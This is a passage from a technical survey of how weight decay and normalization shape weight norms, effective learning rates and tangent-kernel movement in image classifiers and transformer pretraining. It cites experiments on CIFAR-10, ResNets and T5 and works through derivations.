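Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues briefly derive this balance in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019). If $g$ is constant, the norm returns to its balanced value from either side, because longer weights lose more to decay and gain less from gradients. The gap between $\rho^4$ and its balanced value shrinks like $e^{-4\eta\lambda t}$, so most of it closes in about $1/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps.

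The worked example in the previous section had a starting norm of 1, a step size of 0.1 and $g=1$. With a weight decay of 0.0005 added, the squared norm settles at 10 and the effective learning rate at 0.01, over about 5,000 steps.

| Steps | Norm, no decay | Norm, decay | Effective rate, no decay | Effective rate, decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
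| 10,000 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0071 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.00071 | 0.01 |

Decay makes almost no difference for the first thousand steps. After a million, it has kept the layer learning 14 times faster.

The balanced norm depends on the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, so a learning rate schedule changes the norm. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at constant decay lowers the balanced norm by 44% for plain gradient descent, and by 68% for an optimizer whose step length does not depend on the gradient. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports a measured drop of roughly 60% over such a schedule. When the decay coefficient fell in proportion to the learning rate, the norm stayed nearly constant, as expected when the ratio does not change.

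### A constant norm does not keep the weights near their start

At the balance, a step of length $\eta g/\rho$ turns a weight vector of length $\rho$ by an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta g}{\rho^2}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

radians. The size of the gradient has dropped out, as Chiley and colleagues noticed. Smaller gradients lead to shorter weights, and shorter weights turn more easily. In the example the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees per step, for as long as the step size and the decay stay fixed.

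If the steps are pure mini-batch noise, only weight decay affects the average of $w_t\cdot w_0$, which shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. When the norm is constant, this factor is also the average cosine between weights $t$ steps apart. In the example, the average cosine is 0.37 after 20,000 steps and below 0.01 after 100,000.

The weights also drift visibly in real training, where the steps are not pure noise. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for thousands of epochs and found that the distance between the weights at two epochs kept increasing with the time between them. The norm averaged about 39 and the distances reached a similar size, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees between the two weight vectors.

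A bounded norm is not enough for lazy training. It keeps the weights within a ball around zero, but they can still point in any direction, and the shape of a normalized layer's kernel depends only on direction. The penalty that Plenk and colleagues used instead bounds the distance from the starting weights.

A gradient-flow analysis gets even the kernel's scale wrong. With infinitely small steps, the gradient adds nothing to the norm, so decay shrinks the weights toward zero. Li and Arora point out in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (2019) that the weights' direction then follows the same path as without decay, but exponentially faster. After 20,000 steps of the example, this analysis puts the layer's part of the kernel at 7.4 times its starting size, whereas with steps of size 0.1 it is a tenth of that size.

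Large starting weights keep a normalized network lazy when there is no weight decay, but with decay they only delay the end of lazy training. Decay brings a starting norm of 100 below 4 in about 70,000 steps. A starting norm of 10,000, the value for a layer of $10{,}000\times10{,}000$ standard normal weights, takes about 160,000 steps. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the width.

Kernel regression can still describe training when individual weights end up far from their initial values, as long as the distribution of weights across neurons stays close to the initial one. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) studies this case for wide two-layer networks trained with weight decay and added gradient noise. The tangent kernel of such a network is an average over neurons, so it depends only on the distribution of their weights. The noise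 replaces the length that decay removes from the weights. Without noise, decay shrinks the kernel and output of a lazy unnormalized network to zero, although *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) finds that a network in the rich regime reaches a nonzero fixed point.

I don't expect the distribution to stay fixed in an ordinary normalized classifier, because the mini-batch noise has preferred directions and the steps also carry information about the labels.

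### Weight decay as a growing learning rate

Li and Arora used the trade-off between weight norm and step size to remove weight decay from the update altogether. Shrinking the weights by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ has the same effect as leaving them alone and dividing the step size by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$. Gradient descent with fixed $\eta$ and $\lambda$ therefore computes the same sequence of functions as gradient descent with no decay and the step size

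$$\tilde\eta_t=\eta\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{-2t-1}.$$

With momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one, the growth factor comes from a quadratic equation, but the growth is still exponential. For a step size of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, the equivalent step size on CIFAR-10 grows by 48% per epoch. Li and Arora trained a 32-layer residual network with this growing step size, which would be about $4\times10^{12}$ by epoch 80, when the standard schedule first cuts the step size. The squared weight norm grew in proportion, and the network trained normally. They had to freeze the last layer and the scales and offsets of batch normalization, because those weights are not scale-invariant.

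The two runs compute the same outputs at every step, but the tangent kernel keeps a constant scale in one and shrinks exponentially toward zero in the other, where the growing step size exactly makes up for the shrinking kernel. So for normalized layers, growth or shrinkage of the kernel means little without the step size.

### The intrinsic learning rate

Dividing the equation for the squared norm by $\eta$ leaves only two quantities, the ratio $\rho^2/\eta$ and the product $\eta\lambda$, which Li, Lyu and Arora call the intrinsic learning rate. The effective learning rate at the balance is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, and the time to reach the balance is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The initial step size, like the initial norm, has only a temporary effect.

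In the example, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 immediately lowers the effective learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001. The weights are too long for the new balance, so they shrink, and the effective rate rises to 0.0032 over about 50,000 steps. The loss and test error often increase gradually after such a cut, which Li, Lyu and Arora attribute to the rise in the effective rate.

They conjectured that after a time of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ the distribution of the network's outputs no longer depends on how training began. Standard theory guarantees this only after a time exponential in $1/\eta$. To test the conjecture, they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with five random schedules for 500 epochs, then gave all of them the same step size and decay. Accuracy, norm and effective learning rate converged to the same values. After they lowered the step size and removed decay at epoch 1,000,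 all five networks reached about 95% test accuracy. In another experiment, they disturbed the norm of networks already at the balance and found that the recovery time was almost proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

Averaging the weights from two epochs of the same run raised test accuracy by 2 points, but averaging weights from separate runs doesn't give this gain. So the network's outputs stop depending on its starting weights well before its current weights do.

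### Collapse and recovery

The balance depends on $g$ staying roughly constant. When a network fits its training data, the gradients shrink while weight decay continues unchanged. If $g$ falls from 1 to 0.01 in the example, the balanced squared norm falls from 10 to 0.1. Decay alone needs about 46,000 steps to bring the weights down that far. By then the effective learning rate would have risen from 0.01 to 1 and the layer's part of the kernel would have grown a hundredfold, but training usually breaks down before that point.

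Li and Arora proved a version of this for a linear classifier on Gaussian inputs. Stochastic gradient descent finds the right classifier with either batch normalization or weight decay alone, but with both, the error repeatedly rises above a level of order $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, regardless of batch size. When the error is low, the gradients are small, so decay shrinks the weights until a single step moves them away from the solution. Li, Lyu and Arora saw the same behavior in a residual network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradients. The network easily reached perfect training accuracy but could not stay there.

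Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, showed that the breakdowns repeat regularly. They trained a three-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a constant step size for 1,000 epochs, with a decay of 0.001. In the basic experiments every trainable weight was scale-invariant. Each period has three phases:

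- The loss is high, so large gradients lengthen the weights and the effective learning rate falls.
- The network reaches nearly zero training error. Decay now outweighs the gradients, the weights shorten and the effective learning rate rises.
- A few large steps carry the weights out of the low-loss region. The gradients jump, the norm grows quickly, and this brings the effective learning rate down far enough for training to start again.

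For the small network on CIFAR-10, the cycle appeared at step sizes from 0.003 to 0.3, including those with the lowest test error. At 0.001 the weights didn't shrink far enough within 1,000 epochs, and at 1 the loss never became low. The cycle's period was shorter when $\eta\lambda$ was larger. Fixing the weight norm after every step removed the cycle. In a run that would have collapsed at epoch 200, fixing the norm from epoch 150 prevented the collapse. When the norm was fixed from epoch 180, the loss rose once and not again.

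A weaker form of the balance still holds. If $g$ stays between a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $M$, Lobacheva and colleagues show that the squared norm ends up between $\ell\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$ and $M\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. This interval is narrow when the gradients are steady, so the norm looks constant, but if they swing between large and tiny, the interval is wide and the norm can cycle inside it.

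Every collapse also takes the weights farther from where they were. Lobacheva and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between solutions stayed close to 1 within a period but fell across periods. On CIFAR-10 it fell quickly, and combining the predictions from distant periods eventually worked as well as combining two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-100 it fell only to about 0.5. A linearization around a single point could not stay accurate over several periods.

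The cycle also occurs with momentum, trainable output layers and Adam. Practitioners rarely see it because data augmentation makes the network take longer to fit its data, and because ordinary runs are short and lower the step size during training.

### The norm below which the loss spikes

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, worked out how short the weights can get before training becomes unstable. Gradient descent is stable only where the largest curvature of the loss is at most $2/\eta$. For scale-invariant weights the curvature grows as the weights shrink. If it is $h$ at norm 1, it is $h/\rho^2$ at norm $\rho$, so stability requires

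$$\rho\ge\sqrt{\frac{\eta h}{2}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{\eta}{\rho^2}\le\frac2h.$$

Substituting the balanced effective rate gives $h\le 2g/\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. In the example with $g=1$, the balance is stable only if the curvature on the unit sphere is at most 200. Quadrupling the weight decay lowers this limit to 100.

In their MNIST experiments, fully connected networks with batch or layer normalization had more and larger loss spikes as the weight decay rose from 0 to 0.03, while the same networks without normalization had none. Li, Zhou and Xu then tracked the first layer's norm against a threshold of this kind, computed from the curvature along the gradient instead of the largest curvature. Spikes coincided with the periods when the norm stayed below the threshold. The researchers had filtered out brief dips below it, because earlier work had found that these often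 do no harm, so the threshold shows when spikes are a risk but doesn't predict the exact step of a spike.

They also trained a Transformer with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, with decay coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 1. Spikes became more frequent as decay increased. Removing decay from the feed-forward blocks alone made spikes rarer and lowered the loss. A Transformer isn't strictly scale-invariant, and they tested the threshold only on smaller networks and a ResNet-50. The Transformer result therefore supports the mechanism more than the formula.

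### An exact law for the effective learning rate

The balance formula drops terms of order $(\eta\lambda)^2$ and assumes a constant step size. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derived a law that needs neither simplification. Let $a_t=1-\eta_t\lambda_t$ and define the effective rate as $\Phi_t=\eta_t/(a_t\rho_t^2)$. Then

$$\Phi_{t+1}=\frac{B_t\,\Phi_t}{1+\Phi_t^2g_t^2},\qquad B_t=\frac{\eta_{t+1}/\eta_t}{a_t\,a_{t+1}}.$$

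The step size and decay schedules enter only through $B_t$. If $B_t\le1$, the effective rate cannot rise. If $B_t>1$, it rises exactly when $\Phi_tg_t<\sqrt{B_t-1}$. For constant $\eta$ and $\lambda$, $B$ is about $1+2\eta\lambda$, so the threshold is about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, the turning angle from before. Li and Arora's equivalent step size grows by a factor of $B_t$ at step $t$.

To see whether the balance is stable, Amin and colleagues solved a normalized linear regression with equal variance in every input direction. Its state reduces to two numbers, $\Phi$ and the alignment of the weights with the target. Apart from trivial ones, the model has one balance point, where $\Phi$ is close to 2 and the weights jump from one side of the target to the other at every step. The curvature on the sphere is 1 in this model, so the stability limit of Li, Zhou and Xu is also a rate of 2. The balance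 point is unstable, because small deviations from it rotate and grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+a-a^2}$ per step.

Amin and colleagues conclude that constant step size and decay cannot hold a steady balance. I think this is too general. Their model has no mini-batch noise, so its gradient vanishes at the target and the weights must shrink until the steps overshoot. With noise of constant strength, the norm returns to its balance, as the formula for $\rho^4$ shows. Deviations from the balance also grow slowly at ordinary settings. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, a deviation takes about 40,000 steps to grow by a factor of $e$, compared with about 80 steps at the values in their neural network experiments, 0.5 and 0.05.

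The law held to within rounding error in those experiments, which also used it to design schedules that keep $B_t$ at a chosen constant. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at $B=1$, and moving $B$ by 2% either way lowered it by more than 20 percentage points. The effect is this large because the 2% applies at every step. At $B=0.98$ the effective rate falls by a factor of more than 100 million within 1,000 steps, and at $B=1.02$ the weights end up turning by about 8 degrees per step. The best setting, $B=1$, is equivalent to a constant step size with no decay, the case in the previous section.

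Adam's effective rate falls only in proportion to $1/\rho$ as the weights grow, so Adam is slower to correct a rate that is too high.

### The stationary state as an ideal gas

If the noise is steady, the weights wander forever at a fixed norm, and one can ask how often they visit each direction. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, answered this for a simplified model in which the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to the weights. The probability of a direction is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal L/T}$, as for a physical system at temperature $T$, with

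$$T=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}}.$$

In an analogy with an ideal gas, the decay coefficient is the pressure $p$ and half the squared weight norm is the volume $V$. With $g^2=\sigma^2(d-1)$, the norm balance becomes the ideal gas law $pV=RT$, where $R=(d-1)/2$. At this balance, stronger decay makes the norm smaller and a higher temperature $T$ makes it larger.

Since the gas law only restates the balance, a better test is a prediction about entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread. Thermodynamics requires that

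$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta}-\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\lambda}=\frac{d-1}{2}.$$

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. After they smoothed the entropy estimates, the two sides agreed within about 3%. The predicted norm was also accurate, except at large $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

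In a real network the noise differs between directions, so an unknown function replaces the loss in the exponent, and they could not test the predictions that depend on that function. They also chose a narrow network, partly so that it would not fit its data so well that the gradient noise fades. Lobacheva and colleagues found collapses under that condition.

The stationary distribution does not depend on the starting weights. Once training reaches it, the tangent kernel has a steady scale, but its shape depends on the current direction of the weights, and the kernel at initialization has no special role.

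### Keeping a normalized network near its start

Replacing decay toward zero with a pull toward the starting weights changes the picture. Suppose the pull has strength $\beta$ and the steps are pure noise. The weights then hover at a typical distance $D$ from their start, where

$$D^2=\frac{\eta g^2}{2\beta\rho^2}.$$

With a starting norm of 100, a step size of 0.1, $g=1$ and $\beta=0.0005$, the distance from the starting weights is 0.1, and the direction stays within about 0.06 degrees of its starting value throughout training. Decay toward zero at the same strength would have erased the starting direction within a few hundred thousand steps. But with a starting norm of 1, the same pull toward the starting weights lets them turn by about 70 degrees, so this pull keeps the network lazy only if the weights start large.

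With ordinary decay, a kernel account is more likely to hold late in training than early. Li, Lyu and Arora recommend a last phase with the step size cut by a factor of about ten and weight decay turned off. The effective learning rate is then small and cannot rise again, and training behaves more like gradient flow settling into a nearby minimum. A linearization around the weights at the start of that phase might describe it well, but it would use the kernel that earlier training produced.

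## Image classifiers, where kernel movement and its cost have been measured

Researchers have tested whether a fixed kernel can replace ordinary training by freezing the kernel and measuring how much accuracy the classifier loses. They have frozen it at the random starting weights, as a lazy-training analysis assumes, and after some epochs of normal training. Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

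### Convolutional networks forced to be lazy

In 2019 Chizat and colleagues moved VGG-11, a convolutional network without batch normalization, into the lazy regime. They subtracted the network's starting output, multiplied the result by a factor $\alpha$, and trained for 70 epochs on the squared loss divided by $\alpha^2$. Ordinary training has $\alpha=1$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes training lazier by the relative-scale criterion. As $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 10 million, test accuracy fell and then levelled off.

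To give the lazy networks a better chance, they widened VGG-11 eightfold and a residual network sevenfold and switched to cross-entropy. They trained each with $\alpha=1$ and with $\alpha=10^7$. With $\alpha=10^7$, essentially every ReLU neuron was active on the same test images before and after training, strong evidence that the network had stayed close to its linearization.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
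| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide residual network, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide residual network, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Linear method on random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Linear method on hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

The lazy networks lost 28 to 34 points and did much worse than linear methods that also learn no features. But they failed to fit their training data, which a positive definite kernel can always do given enough time. Chizat and colleagues traced this to the eigenvalues of the VGG-11 tangent kernel. On 500 images, the top 0.2% of the eigenvalues were about ten times larger than the rest, which decayed roughly as $1/i$. The lazy network therefore learns the thousandth pattern ten times more slowly than the hundredth. Images of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the problem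 seems to come from the architecture.

Part of the loss therefore comes from unfinished training. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearized convolutional network, with an architecture designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4% accuracy without data augmentation. Using that figure, freezing the kernel lowers accuracy by closer to 13 points than 30.

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" reports an experiment in which a two-layer ReLU network was trained to imitate one with three hidden neurons. In two dimensions, the network fitted the data from both small and large starting weights, but its neurons lined up with the three it was imitating only when the starting weights were small. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples, the test loss rose with the scale of the starting weights until it matched that of the linearized model.

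### When the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel through ordinary training in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They measured kernel distance as one minus the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices at two points in training, the same measure Moroshko and colleagues used for diagonal networks.

Their main network was ResNet-20, a small residual network with batch normalization, trained with a step size of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001. The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs, then moved at a slow, steady speed that never reached zero. The step size normally drops late in training, which could explain a slowdown, so they repeated the run with a constant step size and found the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in a plain convolutional network, in a wider residual network, and in ResNet-20 without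 batch normalization or weight decay.

Those first epochs also determine which solution the network will reach. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, trained each pair of copies on differently ordered mini-batches, and measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. The error rose sharply along this line when they copied the network at the start of training, but hardly at all when they copied it after two to five epochs.

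Fort and colleagues then tested how useful the kernel was at different stages of training. They trained ResNet-20 normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearization at the current weights, and trained the linearized model for another 200 epochs. Linearizing after three or four epochs cut the test error at least threefold compared with linearizing at initialization. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs roughly matched the error of a full 200-epoch run. These figures slightly understate the linearized models' error, because each model was stopped at its lowest test error.

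Linearized training used a step size of 0.001, a hundred times smaller than normal training, so the small steps might have caused some of its disadvantage. To check, Fort and colleagues also continued training the real network at 0.001. The real network still beat its linearization in the first few epochs. After that the two did about equally well, although both remained worse than normal training for tens of epochs. So after the early phase, a frozen kernel describes training with small steps quite well but misses whatever the large steps add.

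The linearized model matches the real network more closely in accuracy than in weights. For a wide residual network, putting the linearized model's trained weights into the real network did not improve its accuracy.

### Movement within a cone

A steady speed over short intervals can mean that the kernel is moving far from where it started or fluctuating around one place. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, distinguished the two by varying the interval. They trained ResNet-20, VGG-16 and the small convolutional network LeNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Kernel distances were large for roughly the first 2,000 steps. Later, the distance between two kernels stayed below the same upper bound whether the interval was short or long. The distance from the kernel at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 rose and then stayed nearly constant.

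The kernel distance depends only on the angle between the kernel and the reference kernel, so an upper limit on the distance confines the kernel to a cone around the reference. A limit of 0.1, for example, would correspond to an angle of 26 degrees.

Zhou and colleagues also switched to linearized training at different steps and continued to step 10,000. Test accuracy generally improved the later they switched, especially after step 2,000, so the kernel's later movement goes along with better accuracy. They present this as a correction to Fort and colleagues, who they say treated the later kernel as approximately fixed. Their new finding is the ceiling, and the correction is not quite fair, because Fort and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that the kernel kept moving and that its accuracy kept improving.

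It is less clear whether movement inside the cone causes the improvement, because switching later also means more steps of normal training, usually at a higher learning rate. The small-step comparison from 2020 suggests that most of the late benefit depends on that higher rate. The cone also doesn't appear in every run. Zhou and colleagues show one in which the kernel kept moving throughout and no second phase appeared, and they don't explain why.

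### How the softmax temperature sets the exit

The factor $\alpha$ has a counterpart in everyday classifiers. Softmax can act on $Z=\beta z$ instead of on the raw logits $z$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, usually left at 1. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, worked out what $\beta$ does to training. With step size $\eta$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \eta\beta^2\,K_t\,\big(Y-\mathrm{softmax}(Z)\big),$$

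where $Y$ holds the labels. As long as the kernel is constant, $\eta$ and $\beta$ matter only through $\eta\beta^2$. Networks with the same starting $Z$ then follow the same path, some faster than others.

The kernel changes because the weights move, and their speed is proportional to $\eta\beta$, so the kernel takes a time of order $1/(\eta\beta)$ to change noticeably. The scaled logits move at a speed proportional to $\eta\beta^2$, so in that time they move by about $\eta\beta^2/(\eta\beta)=\beta$. A network with small $\beta$ therefore leaves its linearization before its predictions have changed much, while one with large $\beta$ can finish training first.

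This fits the earlier estimate for wide networks, in which the kernel moves substantially once the margin reaches $\gamma\sqrt m$, for kernel margin $\gamma$ and width $m$. With an inverse temperature, the weights need to travel only $q/(\beta\gamma)$ to reach a scaled margin $q$, so the exit comes at $q\approx\beta\gamma\sqrt m$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and a width of 10,000:

| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | Scaled margin at exit | Logistic loss at exit |
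| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 10 | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| 10 | 100 | $4\times10^{-44}$ |

The size of the starting logits instead sets how long the network takes to change its initial predictions, a time proportional to $\|Z_0\|/(\eta\beta^2)$, and shifts the exit only by a factor of order 1. Final accuracy barely depended on this size unless the starting logits were very large.

On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network without batch normalization performed best at $\beta\approx0.01$. Performance was worse at large $\beta$ and roughly constant once $\beta$ was large enough, as expected if those networks stay near their linearization. The best step size $\eta$ scaled like $1/\beta$, so $1/(\eta\beta)$ is a fixed number of steps, and well-tuned networks all leave the linear regime at about the same step. Those with small $\beta$ have learned much less by then. The scaled logits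 of well-tuned networks also ended training at similar sizes, except in runs with very large starting logits, so the gain from small $\beta$ doesn't come from lower confidence.

A smaller $\beta$ isn't always better, though. Below 0.01, some runs failed, which lowered the average over ten random seeds even though the best runs were strong. With batch normalization, the best $\beta$ was about 10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, $\beta=0.3$ raised accuracy from 76.51% to 77.37%, slightly more than label smoothing did (77.17%). Agarwala and colleagues can't predict the best $\beta$ for a given architecture.

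### Which cause moved the kernel?

Uniform growth of the kernel cannot explain these measurements, because it does not change the cosine. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) removes scale in another way, dividing each kernel value by the lengths of the two inputs' gradients. In one of its experiments, as training went on, the 100 inputs nearest to a given example under this normalized kernel came to be ones with the same label, so the kernel's shape changed in a way that helps classification.

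However, uneven growth across layers can change the kernel's shape without changing the direction of any weights. In the earlier example, the normalized hidden layer's part of the kernel shrank 14-fold as its weights grew, while the output layer's part stayed the same. If the two parts start at equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.5, norm growth alone brings the kernel distance from the start to 0.11. Ruling this out requires recording each layer's weight norm along with the kernel.

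The evidence for rotation is better. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by the cone-effect group, compares the directions of the weight vector at different times, ignoring its length. The path changed direction at around step 2,500 for VGG-16. For ResNet-20 it did so between steps 100 and 500, and the kernel settled down in the same window. Before this point, a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$ was enough to send training to a different solution. The matching timing doesn't show that the change in direction caused the kernel to settle, or the reverse.

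Weight decay can keep rotating the weights of a normalized network indefinitely, as described in the previous section. With these settings for ResNet-20, momentum makes each step effectively about ten times larger, so mini-batch noise alone would take roughly 10,000 steps, or 26 epochs at a batch size of 128, to erase the weights' direction. This is much too slow to explain the first three epochs, though it may contribute to the later drift. The pattern also appeared without normalization or decay, so it doesn't require this rotation.

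The slow weight growth that cross-entropy causes on separable data is even less likely to have caused the early kernel movement. Yu and colleagues saw the kernel diverge on MNIST over 100,000 epochs, whereas here the kernel changes mostly before the network has fitted its data. By the estimate above, these networks behave as if $\beta\gamma\sqrt m$ were around 1 or less.

The role of width is mostly untested. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern in a wider residual network, but neither they nor the cone-effect group varied the width of one architecture in steps. Doing so on a whole dataset would require a lot of memory. The full tangent kernel of CIFAR-10 has 500,000 rows, one for each image and class, and takes a terabyte to store in single precision. Because of memory limits, *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), a study of kernels under large step sizes,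 used about 2,000 images from two classes. The CIFAR-10 kernel matrices in the 2026 interpolation paper cover 100 images.

### What the kernel view still gets right

The initial kernel describes the very beginning of training, even for networks that may later leave the kernel regime. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that, for well-behaved input distributions, a simple linear model of the inputs can mimic a two-layer network early in training, without requiring a disproportionately large width. They showed that the tangent kernel at initialization is close to a simple transformation of the inner products between inputs. Their experiments suggest that deeper and convolutional networks behave similarly.

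If the linear phase is short, this is compatible with the finding that the kernel moves fastest in the first epochs. Fort and colleagues measured the kernel's speed over intervals of 0.4 epochs, about 150 steps at a batch size of 128, so their measurements would not show a linear phase of a few dozen steps.

Late in training, the frozen-kernel description can work again, but with a different kernel from the one at the start. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked a vision transformer for 800 epochs on ten training images. The kernel approached a reference kernel within about 50 epochs, and its values looked practically identical from epoch 219 onwards. The paper presents this as support for NTK analysis. The result supports a constant kernel only late in training, since the large initial gap to the reference shows that the kernel was different at the start. Ten images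 is also a very small sample.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, defend the original theory more directly. They dispute the claim that networks in the lazy regime learn no features, arguing that tiny changes in single neurons can add up across a layer, as Liu and colleagues pointed out for weights. In a ReLU network trained on text, the last hidden layer moved by a Euclidean distance of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000, while the largest change in any single neuron was about 0.1. They also prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden-layer activations changes during training, even at infinite width.

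The layer does move, but this is compatible with a constant kernel. The kernel contains the inner product of the layer's activations divided by the width, so a change in the inner product matters only if it is comparable to the width. If activations have a typical size of 1, the layer's length is about 100 at the smaller width and 173 at the larger, and it moved by 5% and 6% of its length, respectively. Both this fraction and the largest single-neuron change increased with width, which the theory does not predict. Two widths are too few to tell whether that is a trend.

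As an infinitely wide network gets deeper, its limiting NTK eventually yields a predictor that ignores the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that ReLU networks keep a meaningful prediction if depth and stopping time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset. The theorem covers squared loss and widths far larger than the depth, so it doesn't bear on the classifiers above. An earlier comparison that they cite is more relevant to those classifiers. In it, NTK predictors often outperformed finite-width networks but usually did worse than ordinary convolutional ones.

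For classifiers that do stay lazy, the kernel can predict how much outcomes vary as well as their average. Plenk and colleagues used it to compute the spread in trained networks' predictions when only the random starting weights differ. The computed spread closely matched the spread among networks they retrained from different starting weights.

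## Weight growth in transformer pretraining

Large language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each token (a word or piece of a word) gather information from other tokens. Pretraining teaches them to predict hidden or upcoming tokens in a large body of text, often over hundreds of thousands of steps. Their tangent kernels are far harder to compute than those of small image classifiers, but their weight norms are easy to record, so most of the evidence on whether the weights stay near their starting values during pretraining consists of norm measurements.

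### The square-root law in T5

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020), Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues examined 104 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the pretraining of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of the encoder weights grew in proportion to $\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps ($r^2=1.00$). The norm grew faster in later layers, but it was proportional to $\sqrt t$ in every layer. The cosine similarity between successive checkpoints quickly approached 1, which they interpreted as a sign that the direction of the weights converges.

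The cosine similarities between successive checkpoints don't establish that the direction of the weights converges. A random walk with steps of constant size also has a norm proportional to $\sqrt t$, and the similarity between its positions at checkpoints $k$ and $k+1$ is about $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$, which is 0.95 at $k=10$ and 0.995 at $k=100$. Yet its direction still turns by about 45 degrees every time the number of steps doubles. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart would distinguish a random walk from convergence.

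Merrill and colleagues also trained language models with 38 million parameters on two small text collections, Wikitext-2 and the Penn Treebank. They tried two standard designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where layer normalization sits relative to the residual connection. The pre-norm models predicted text much better, but the weight norm grew in every run.

To explain the growth, they proved that a pre-norm transformer encoder without biases is approximately homogeneous, with an error that vanishes exponentially as the weights grow. They then considered two possible directions for the training steps. If the steps pointed along the weights, as Ji and Telgarsky showed for homogeneous networks on separable data, T5's learning rate schedule would allow growth as fast as $e^{\sqrt t}$. If the steps were perpendicular to the weights, as in normalized networks, the norm would grow like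 $\sqrt t$. In T5 the cosine between step and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to near zero, which supports the perpendicular explanation. Separability is also implausible for a pretraining corpus, because the same context can continue in different ways, so no model can drive the loss to zero.

### From larger weights to sharper attention

In an attention head, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The inner product of one token's query with another's key is a score. Softmax turns a query's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses those weights to average the value vectors.

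Merrill and colleagues argue that growing weights push this computation toward a discrete limit, which they call saturation:

1. Suppose that after long training the weights are close to $c(t)\,\theta'$, where $\theta'$ is a fixed vector with no zero entries and $c(t)$ grows without limit.
2. The network then behaves more and more like $f(x;c\,\theta')$ for very large $c$.
3. Multiplying the input of a sigmoid or tanh by a large number turns it into a step function. Multiplying the scores in a softmax by a large number puts all the weight on the highest score, or splits it equally among tied ones.
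4. Each head therefore either selects the best-matching token or takes a plain average over several.

Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights of pretrained models by 1,000 and compared the internal representations before and after. The cosine similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, 0.65 for RoBERTa, and lower still for BERT. In untrained models it was close to zero, except in T5. The small language models reached 1.00. In the Penn Treebank models, most heads attended either to about one token or to about 41, the average number available.

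The small models were more saturated than T5, even though they trained for only five passes over small datasets. Merrill and colleagues suggest that size, initialization or the optimizer may explain the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate norm growth as the cause of saturation.

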